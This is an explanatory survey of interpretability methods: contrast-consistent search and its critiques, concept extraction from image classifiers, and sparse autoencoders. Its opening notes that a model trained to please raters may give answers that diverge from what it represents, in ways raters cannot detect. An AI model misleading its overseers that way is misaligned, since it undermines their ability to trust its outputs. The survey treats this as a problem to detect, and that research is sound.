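A model's own answers aren't a reliable guide to what it takes to be true. A model trained to imitate text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for truth in the model's activations, without using labels or the model's outputs. They reasoned that a representation of truth has to be logically consistent, and that few other features would be.

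### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes one version of each question that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", runs both through the frozen model, and records the activation at the last token of each, *h*⁺ for "Yes" and *h*⁻ for "No".

The two differ most obviously in their final word. To remove the effect of this difference, the researcher subtracts the average *h*⁺ from every *h*⁺ and the average *h*⁻ from every *h*⁻, and usually rescales both sets. A linear probe can then no longer succeed by calling every "Yes" version true.

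The probe turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ is an S-shaped function that maps large negative numbers to nearly 0 and large positive ones to nearly 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

*L* = (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the probabilities of the two versions sum to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term measures confidence and is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero.

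| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To answer a question, the probe averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, and the answer is yes if the result is above 0.5. However, the loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them is false, so the claim that both are true is also false. Whichever group the probe puts that claim in is the "false" group.

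### The results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because its training included nine of the datasets. "Calibrated" answers use a threshold that makes the model choose each answer half the time.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts |
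|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| The model's own answers, calibrated | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Supervised probe | 83.7 | 2.4 |

CCS was four percentage points more accurate than the calibrated answers of models such as GPT-J and T5, and it depended less on the wording of the prompt. These models are far weaker than today's. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, so it had not just learned which answer was more common in one dataset.

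Burns and colleagues also tried to separate what a model represents from what it outputs by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that telescopes work by means of eye beams. The calibrated accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they found similar results with correct answers in the prompt, so the prefix may have only confused the model rather than led it to answer falsely, which would make this weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. UnifiedQA was also the only model with a large drop, and CCS held up only on activations from its encoder, the part that processes the input. On activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

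### Any property of the question will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. A probe for that property gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of a question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for a question that doesn't.

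| Question | Correct answer | Mentions an animal | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does 22 + 59 equal 237? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe answers half the questions correctly, and reversing its answers doesn't help, yet its loss is as low as possible. The consistency term is zero because *a*(*q*) + 1 − *a*(*q*) − 1 = 0. The confidence term is zero because either *a*(*q*) or 1 − *a*(*q*) is 0. Neither step depends on what *a* stands for, which proves the first theorem, that for every yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe with the lowest possible loss predicts exactly that property. As with the four-word vocabulary, there are 16 possible labellings, and only one gives the correct answer to every question.

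Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers imperfect ones. We can convert any probe into another with the same loss but any chosen set of answers. For each answer that has to change, we replace *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, so it is still 0.1 away from one.

This works only if the confidence term is corrected. In the original loss, the term falls from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.1² = 0.01 after the change, because it is low for values near 0 but not for values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the square of the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.01 both before and after the change.

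The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. For example, if the activations contained nothing about animals, a linear probe could not detect animals in new questions. The theorems do show that a low loss alone is not evidence that a probe has found truth. The property a probe learns depends on the activations, the prompt and the training procedure, so it has to be determined by experiment.

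### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to prompts and checked what the probes learned. They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of T5 with 11 billion each, one trained to follow instructions. They trained each type of probe 50 times with different random seeds.

The probes were supposed to detect whether film reviews from the IMDb dataset were favourable. Half of the prompts ended with the random word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes had classified the ordinary reviews well, but with the added words their accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Many CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, while others that differed only in their random starting weights did not. The added words affected the instruction-trained T5 less.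 With DBpedia, a dataset of text topics, methods other than CCS still found the right answer on Chinchilla.

The prompts now included a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies, on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes on Chinchilla predicted her opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. On the instruction-trained T5, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similar result.

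Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same scores by detecting only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. The scores therefore don't show that these probes found what Alice believes.

**An implied opinion.** In this experiment, Alice answered example questions about the topic of a text. She was an anti-capitalist and gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. The researchers then tested the probes on new texts, before Alice had answered. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given about companies, but did well on other topics. Probes based on simpler methods remained accurate, as did all the probes on the instruction-trained T5.

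The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and changed only the instructions, without adding a distractor. Telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally and avoid myths made the unsupervised probes more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for the model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such details. However, the instructions may also change which facts the model retrieves, so the change in accuracy isn't necessarily due to a flaw in the probe.

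### How much does consistency contribute?

A simpler method omits the consistency requirement. It takes the difference *h*⁺ − *h*⁻ for each question, finds the direction in which these differences vary most (the top principal component), and classifies each question by the sign of its difference along that direction. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, its average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

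Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, explain part of the similarity. CCS answers yes when *p*⁺ is greater than *p*⁻. Since σ always increases, this happens exactly when

*w* · (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) > 0

CCS therefore also classifies questions only by the difference between the two activations. Fry and colleagues replaced its loss with one that favours directions where the two activations are far apart and their midpoint is close to zero. Across five datasets and four sets of activations, the new loss averaged 75.6% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for the top principal component. They used labels to choose the balance between the two goals, so the method was not fully unsupervised.

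Random directions reached 63.9% accuracy. The scoring raises this figure, because a probe that is right 40% of the time counts as 60% once its answers are reversed. But the result also suggests that much of the accuracy comes from how the pairs are built, before any training. The two texts in a pair are identical except for the answer, so they differ in few ways, and one of these is which text is true. Fry and colleagues conclude that this construction explains the success of CCS more than the exact loss does.

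They also advise against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. On one dataset, the probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave more confident outputs than the probe on its decoder, but it was right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which extends CCS with measures of robustness, still treats the output as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true.

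More recent experiments show that consistency matters in some cases. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7b with each term of the loss separately. On five datasets where full CCS scored 87% to 100%, probes trained with only the confidence term scored 81% to 100%, and those trained with only the consistency term scored 60% to 70%. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which activations vary a lot, and the way the pairs are built often makes truth one of those directions.

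But truth was apparently no longer the largest difference on some datasets when Schouten and Bloem took the activation at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer. For statements about cities, the top principal component scored 51%, while the median CCS probe scored 98%. On Amazon reviews, they scored 53% and 93%.

Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should be measured relative to how much the activations vary. Suppose the two versions of a question have the values 0.01 and 0.01 along one direction, and 5 and −4.9 along another. The sums are 0.02 and 0.1, so the first direction is more consistent in absolute terms, even though it doesn't separate the versions at all. Relative to the size of the values, the second direction is far better. A search based on relative consistency has an exact solution, so its result doesn't depend on random starting weights. With CCS, that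 dependence produced a standard deviation of 14 points around an average accuracy of 71% on one dataset. The new method was about as accurate as CCS on the datasets where CCS worked. It doesn't answer Farquhar and colleagues' objection, because any property that gives the two versions opposite values is also consistent in the relative sense.

### Removing the distractors

It is not obvious why CCS can detect "Banana" at all, since the word appears in both versions of a question and should cancel out of the difference. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the model may also represent combinations of features. Imagine that one entry of the activation depends on both the answer and the added word:

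| End of the prompt | Value of the entry | After ordinary normalisation | After normalising each word's prompts separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | +1 | +1 | 0 |

In this entry, the "positive" versions average zero over the whole dataset, as do the "negative" ones, so ordinary normalisation leaves it unchanged. A probe can then use the entry to give the two versions opposite values, and its answer will depend only on the added word. If we instead normalise the "Banana" prompts and the "Shed" prompts separately, the entry becomes zero everywhere. Separate normalisation does not remove an entry that records which version is true, provided each group contains as many favourable reviews as unfavourable ones.

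In practice, researchers don't know what the distractors are. Laurito and colleagues therefore average the two activations in each pair and use a clustering algorithm to group similar averages. One version in every pair is true and the other false, so truth should mostly cancel out of the average and not affect the groups. They normalise within each group and then train the probe as usual. These are their results for the language model Mistral-7B:

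| Distractor | Probe | Ordinary normalisation (%) | Cluster normalisation (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The distractors also had less effect than in the earlier study. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes did no better than chance on sentiment when Alice gave her opinion, but only a few had learned to predict her opinion. In the experiment with the implied opinion, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier result on any of three models, because the probes stayed accurate under both kinds of normalisation.

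Cluster normalisation didn't make the probes less sensitive to instructions. On a set of statements that included common misconceptions, CCS with cluster normalisation scored 65% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt introduced a careful professor. With ordinary normalisation, the scores were 66% and 76%. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the model's own knowledge from its representation of a character's knowledge.

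### Adding more relations

Another reply is to require more of a concept than consistency under negation. Kaarel Hänni, writing on the forum LessWrong for a small research team, proposed listing the relations a concept should satisfy and then searching a model for features that satisfy them. He compares this to Ramsification, which gives a theory's new terms, such as "electron" and "charge", whatever meanings make the most of its statements true. CCS does this with a very short theory, in which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values and one of them is clearly true.

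A theory with more rules excludes more probes that track something other than truth. For example, the answer to "Are cats mammals, and does 22 + 59 equal 237?" should be yes only if both parts are true. The animal probe classifies the part about cats as true and the sum as false, but classifies the combination as true because it mentions an animal. A search that included the rule for "and" would penalise this probe. Hänni also suggests using the laws of probability and modus ponens, the rule that if *P* is true and *P* implies *Q*, then *Q* is true.

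Logical rules still allow many assignments of truth values, because they only relate claims to one another. If *n* simple claims are logically independent, each can be true or false regardless of the others, and their values determine the values of all their combinations. This gives 2ⁿ assignments that break no rule. One of them makes every simple claim about an animal true and every other simple claim false. A model is unlikely to represent anything so artificial, but the rules allow it.

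Hänni recognises the same problem in a search for preferences. The value of a lottery should be the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities. The strength of a model's preference for each prize meets this condition, but so does each prize's weight in kilograms. His team had not yet tested the new proposals when he wrote the post.

In a language model, the features a probe is most likely to mistake for the model's own knowledge are representations of other people's beliefs. Representing what members of a political movement or believers in a superstition would say helps the model predict internet text, and these beliefs may be largely consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding consistency relations will remove crude distractors such as "Banana" but not simulated beliefs. Burns argued in 2022 that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers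 could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there would be so few.

### Label-free probes in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies confirm that these unsupervised methods depend on salience, meaning how strongly a feature shows up in the differences between activations. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compared supervised and unsupervised probes at every layer of models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The unsupervised probes' performance changed abruptly between layers. The study attributes this to their assumption that the desired feature is the most salient one, whereas a supervised probe only needs the feature to be present. Farquhar and colleagues had clearly seen the same problem on T5, where a supervised probe could classify topics but every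 unsupervised method performed at about chance.

Label-free methods that don't use linear probes have a similar limit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a language model can easily predict from one another. To show where the method fails, the paper used an invented preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters which of two poems was better. The method did no better than random guessing, because the model didn't already associate quality with mentions of the sun.

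Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because truth is the most salient feature, half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They removed these advantages one at a time and tested several methods on Llama 3.1, including CCS, principal components, prompting, and a supervised probe trained on simple number comparisons in the hope that it would generalize to harder tasks.

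- **More salient features.** Some datasets had a competing feature that was unrelated to the correct answer. For political statements, the prompt asked either whether a statement was accurate or which political side it favoured. Most methods found the political side in both cases, so they did well on one task and badly on the other.
- **Unbalanced examples.** In one dataset, sequences of computer commands were either safe or malicious, and the share of safe examples in the training set was 50%, 99% or 100%. A lack of balance is a particular problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" version is true, and subtracting their average removes truth along with the word "Yes".
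- **Questions without an answer.** A mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements tested whether the methods would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics.

No method performed reliably well on any of these challenges. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised predictors, and mixing unsupervised training with labels from easier tasks. Both approaches helped in some cases but didn't solve the problems. In their evaluation, they used labels to decide which direction meant "true", which gave the unsupervised probes some help.

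CCS is therefore still useful for finding candidate truth directions, but researchers can't rely on it without labels to check the result. Most work on truth probes still uses labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) identifies CCS as the only unsupervised method among those it reviews, and reports that probes trained with limited supervision generalise reasonably well. Relying on labels brings back the original difficulty, because people can only supply and check labels for statements they can judge.

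## Do concepts extracted from an image classifier account for its decisions?

Concepts extracted without labels can often reproduce an image classifier's top-ranked class, but most published methods reproduce the rest of its output badly. The extraction also depends on choices that the classifier doesn't determine. As with CCS, the training objective doesn't specify any particular concept, so someone has to interpret the resulting directions afterwards. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, divides the main methods into those that cluster activations and those that factorise a matrix of them.

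### Clustering pieces of images

TCAV can only test concepts that an analyst has already thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which looks for concepts automatically. ACE takes about 50 images of one class, such as police vans, and cuts each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes every segment to a full image, passes it through the network, and groups the segments whose activations are close together. After discarding segments that fit their group poorly, it gives each group a TCAV score for the class.

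Thirty people tested the groups of images that ACE found using the image classifier Inception-V3. They picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less when describing a group in one word, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Both names suit the images, but they imply different things about the network, because a person detector should respond to a pair of legs and a face detector should not.

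The groups affect the network's output. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected contained a jersey. They also scattered pieces of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages.

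### Factorising the activations

ACE puts each segment in a single group, although a picture of a wheel on asphalt contains two concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allow several concepts per image, in different amounts. They collect the images that a network assigns to one class, correctly or not, cut crops from them and record the activation of each crop. The activations become the rows of a matrix *A*, which they approximate by the product of two smaller matrices:

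*A* ≈ *UW*, with no negative entries in *U* or *W*

Each row of *W* is a concept, meaning a direction in activation space, and each row of *U* lists how much of each concept one crop contains. The algorithm adjusts *U* and *W* in turn to reduce the squared difference between *A* and *UW*. Because negative numbers are not allowed, concepts can only add to each other and cannot cancel out. A person names each concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

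Fel and colleagues measure a concept's importance by multiplying the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and passing the altered activations through the rest of the network. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the resulting variation in the class score due to that concept, alone or in combination with others.

In one experiment, people studied a network's predictions, with or without explanations, and then guessed its answers on new images. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, they were right 94% of the time with CRAFT and 62% without any explanation. CRAFT didn't help for kit foxes and red foxes, where they were right 52% of the time with it and 60% without.

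### Two factorisations of the same activations

In an invented example with three crops and two concepts, the first factorisation gives the concepts as (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The second gives them as (3, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4).

| Crop | Activation | Amounts in the first factorisation | Amounts in the second factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 4) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 4) | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
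| 3 | (1, 3, 4) | 1 and 3 | 0 and 1 |

Both reproduce every activation exactly. For crop 1, the first gives 3 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (3, 1, 4), and the second gives 1 × (3, 1, 4). Crop 1 also contains the most of the first concept in both, so an analyst would look at the same picture and probably give the concept the same name.

The explanations still disagree. Suppose the class score is the second entry of the activation, which is 1 for crop 1. In the first factorisation, the whole score comes from the second concept, so deleting the first concept changes nothing. In the second factorisation, the whole score comes from the first concept, so deleting it reduces the score to zero.

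The activations fit both accounts, so the choice between them depends on the method. Requiring non-negative numbers excludes many factorisations but allows both of these. Preferring concepts with many zeros would select the first, and preferring amounts with many zeros would select the second. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the solution is generally not unique, but report that their results varied little between runs. This shows that their algorithm tends to reach similar solutions, though others might fit equally well.

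In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) work out when a method is certain to recover the components that generated the images, apart from their order and scale. They assume throughout that the activation is a reversible linear mixture of the components. Principal component analysis succeeds if the components are uncorrelated, differ in variance and lie at right angles in activation space. Independent component analysis doesn't need right angles, but the components must be statistically independent, and at most one may be normally distributed.

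Real concepts often violate these assumptions. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, and Leemann and colleagues describe a network that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. They propose two methods that tolerate such correlations, one of which assumes that each component affects different pixels. Every guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how the images were generated. The guarantees are also about the components of the images, and a classifier may not use all of them.

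The explanation also depends on how a person or another model names the concepts. In one of CRAFT's examples, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. Fel and colleagues attribute the mistake to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". CRAFT had extracted its concepts from images the network classified as shovels, in which people clearing snow often wear ski pants. The astronaut's legs could only be matched to concepts from those images, and the researchers chose the names. They concede that some concepts are hard to label and that this can encourage confirmation bias.

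### Can the concepts reproduce the output?

A common test of faithfulness uses a surrogate, a function that approximates the classifier's output from the explanation alone. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue that earlier tests overstated the faithfulness of concepts, and that each new method came with its own test, so nobody could compare the results.

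They first criticize tests that delete the most important concepts and measure how much the output changes. Painting a segment grey or setting a concept to zero may not remove the whole concept, and may affect others. It can also create inputs or activations unlike anything the network normally processes. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) acknowledge in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, an earlier version of the work, that this last problem is milder just before the output, where the remaining computation is linear.

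They also object to two earlier surrogates. ICE, another factorisation method, rebuilds the activation from the concepts and passes it through the classifier's final layer. ConceptSHAP trains a small neural network to rebuild the activation, adding a million parameters that the user never sees. Neither surrogate uses the importance scores that form part of the explanation, and both tests check only the predicted or correct class.

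Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, uses a surrogate with nothing to train. For each class it computes

class score = Σₖ (importance of concept *k*) × (amount of concept *k*)

and adds the classifier's constant for that class. They measure the average error in the scores of all classes, and the error in the probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the classifier's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate's are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is 0.2. It is 0 for identical probabilities and can't exceed 1.

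To check the measure, they constructed an exact explanation of ResNet-50, which they had fine-tuned to recognise 101 kinds of object. It has one concept per class: the direction of the final layer's weight vector for that class, with the vector's length as its importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. A sound measure should report no error for the exact explanation and larger errors as the randomness increases. These are the probability errors:

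| Surrogate | Exact explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate doesn't use importances, so its score doesn't change when they are random. ConceptSHAP's surrogate did far better with random concepts than with the exact explanation, so its score reflects how well the surrogate was trained. The trained classifiers in Schmalwasser and colleagues' concept bottlenecks also did well with random projections. The check somewhat favours SURF, because the exact explanation has the same form as SURF's surrogate and must therefore score perfectly under that surrogate.

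### How published methods fare

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. "Agreement" is the share of images for which the surrogate and the classifier rank the same class first. The rank correlation measures how closely their full rankings of the classes match.

| Method | Probability error | Agreement (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
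| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7 | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2 | 0.366 |

CRAFT's surrogate usually picked the right class, but its probability error was almost the same as the completely random explanation's. Scale may account for part of this error. Sobol indices are shares of variation between 0 and 1, and CRAFT doesn't present them as weights for a sum. Used as weights, they can shrink all the scores and flatten the probabilities, and they can't represent a concept that counts against a class. But rank correlation, which ignores scale, also showed almost no relation between CRAFT's ordering of the classes and the classifier's.

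Kumar and Ahuja suggest that many methods fail because they extract each class's concepts only from images of that class. These methods then have to use concepts found in pictures of dogs to explain why a picture of a ship gets a low score for "dog". MCD and HU-MCD do better partly because each of their concepts is a subspace with several dimensions instead of a single direction. Adding concepts didn't reliably help CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE, which improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

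Results on other tasks were also mixed. For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the surrogate's estimate differed from the network's by an average of 3.67 years with a sparse autoencoder and 32.6 years with CDISCO.

SURF applies only to the final layer, and Kumar and Ahuja stress that it doesn't measure whether people can understand the concepts. Their exact explanation has no error, but its only concept for a class is the classifier's own weight vector, which would naturally be named after the class. A user therefore learns nothing from it about what the network recognises in a picture. The 2025 version also includes a method that chooses concepts to maximise faithfulness, and its error was at least 30% lower than that of the best earlier method. With enough concepts, this method can recover the layer's weights.

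### Keeping the predictions the same

A factorisation can rebuild an activation closely and still change the prediction. Suppose an activation is (10, 0.1), its reconstruction is (10, 0), and a class score is 100 times the second entry. The reconstruction is off by only 0.1, but the score falls from 10 to 0. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found such failures in practice. They took images that a network classified correctly and passed CRAFT's reconstructions of their activations through the network's final layer. For the class "train", only 40% of the predictions were still correct.

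FACE adds a penalty to the factorisation:

½ ‖*A* − *UW*‖² + λ · KL(predictions from *A* ‖ predictions from *UW*)

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are the same. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

On ImageNet, the average divergence for ResNet-34 was 0.220 with FACE and 0.240 with CRAFT. The gap was much wider for MobileNetV2 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where the divergence was 0.296 with FACE and 0.793 with CRAFT. Some improvement is expected because FACE is trained to reduce this divergence. FACE also did better on deletion tests, although Kumar and Ahuja distrust tests of this kind. FACE still leaves some discrepancy. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.220 allows a probability error of up to 0.33.

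The penalty also changes the concepts. For photographs of people with grey hair, CRAFT's main concept showed hair, while FACE's showed facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. But the penalty depends only on the product *UW*, which is the same for both factorisations in the invented example, so they receive the same penalty even though they credit the class score to different concepts. FACE excludes factorisations that distort the predictions, but it can't choose between those that preserve them equally well.

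The results also depend on λ. On ImageNet and COCO, a weak penalty (λ = 10⁻⁵) improved the results, while values of 1,000 or more made the deletion and insertion scores much worse. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the scores kept improving until λ reached about 100,000. Bhusal and colleagues haven't tested whether people find FACE's concepts easier to understand.

### Concepts inside the network

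*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) needs no surrogate because it makes the concepts part of the classifier. It inserts a sparse autoencoder into a network made of B-cos layers. The later layers receive only the activation that the autoencoder rebuilds from its concepts, so the output can't depend on anything the concepts leave out.

A B-cos layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the input, and adds no constant. For a given image, the later layers therefore combine into a single matrix, and each class score is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts. In one example, a "yellow" concept contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The same calculation divides each concept's value exactly among the pixels. All classes share one set of concepts, so a user can compare how much each concept contributes to two competing classes. When the network mistook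 basketball for volleyball, concepts for balls and jerseys contributed to both scores.

The additional layer reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points. Deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the class score faster than deleting them in the order set by Sobol indices or gradients. In a study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts much easier to interpret than the individual channels of an ordinary B-cos network.

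These exact sums describe the modified network, whose predictions can differ from those of the original. They also don't show that the learned dictionary is the only suitable one. In the invented example, both factorisations give exact sums for crop 1's score, but the two concepts contribute 0 and 1 under the first factorisation, and 1 and 0 under the second.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measure whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. They use DINOv2, a separately trained vision model, to compare the regions that activate the concept, and subtract the similarity expected for random regions. The concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for ordinary channels. This shows that DINOv2 represents the regions similarly, but not what they have in common.

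The researchers named the concepts using CLIP-Dissect, a tool that matches each concept to a common English word, and chose the best of its top three suggestions. They chose "flexible" for a concept they themselves described as "limbs", and "rugby" for one they described as "person with shirt".

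## Do sparse autoencoders find the model's features or their own?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a language model's activations into features that people can often name, but it does much the same for a model with random weights. SAEs that are partly random also score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. So researchers can't use these tests to determine whether an SAE has found something the model learned, though it may have.

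### From an activation to a list of features

Like a matrix factorisation, an SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of learned directions, but it usually has many more directions than the activation has entries. The larger number is motivated by the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are present at once.

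An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present in the activation *h*, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D*, the dictionary, is one feature's direction, and researchers usually fix its length at one. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α Σⱼ *z*ⱼ

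The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and α sets the penalty's strength. A popular variant, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z* instead of using a penalty.

The penalty affects which features the SAE finds. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild it exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7α, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5α. The second option has the lower penalty even if the network produced the activation by adding two separate concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions a related effect, in which a feature for words starting with L may stay off for "lion" because a separate "lion" feature is already on.

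### Names and scores for thousands of features

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. In this process, called automated interpretation, the model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. A model then uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The original version scores the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In later versions, the model makes a yes-or-no classification, either of whether a passage activates the feature ("detection") or of whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate it ("fuzzing").

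In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the original score to argue for SAEs. They trained SAEs on small Pythia models and compared the features with single entries of the activation, random directions, principal components and independent components. The SAE features scored far higher in early layers, but only about as high as independent components in layer 4, and had almost no advantage in the last layer. Individual scores varied widely. For example, a description about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

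They also tested whether the model uses the features. For a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", they replaced feature values with those from a sentence in which Vanessa takes Bob's place. They needed to replace fewer SAE features than principal components to bring the model's predictions close to those for the second sentence. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage. In another experiment, removing a feature that responds to apostrophes mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s".

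The random directions in this study were a weak baseline for the interpretability scores, because they involved no training. Two later studies used baselines that kept most of the training and randomised either the language model or part of the SAE.

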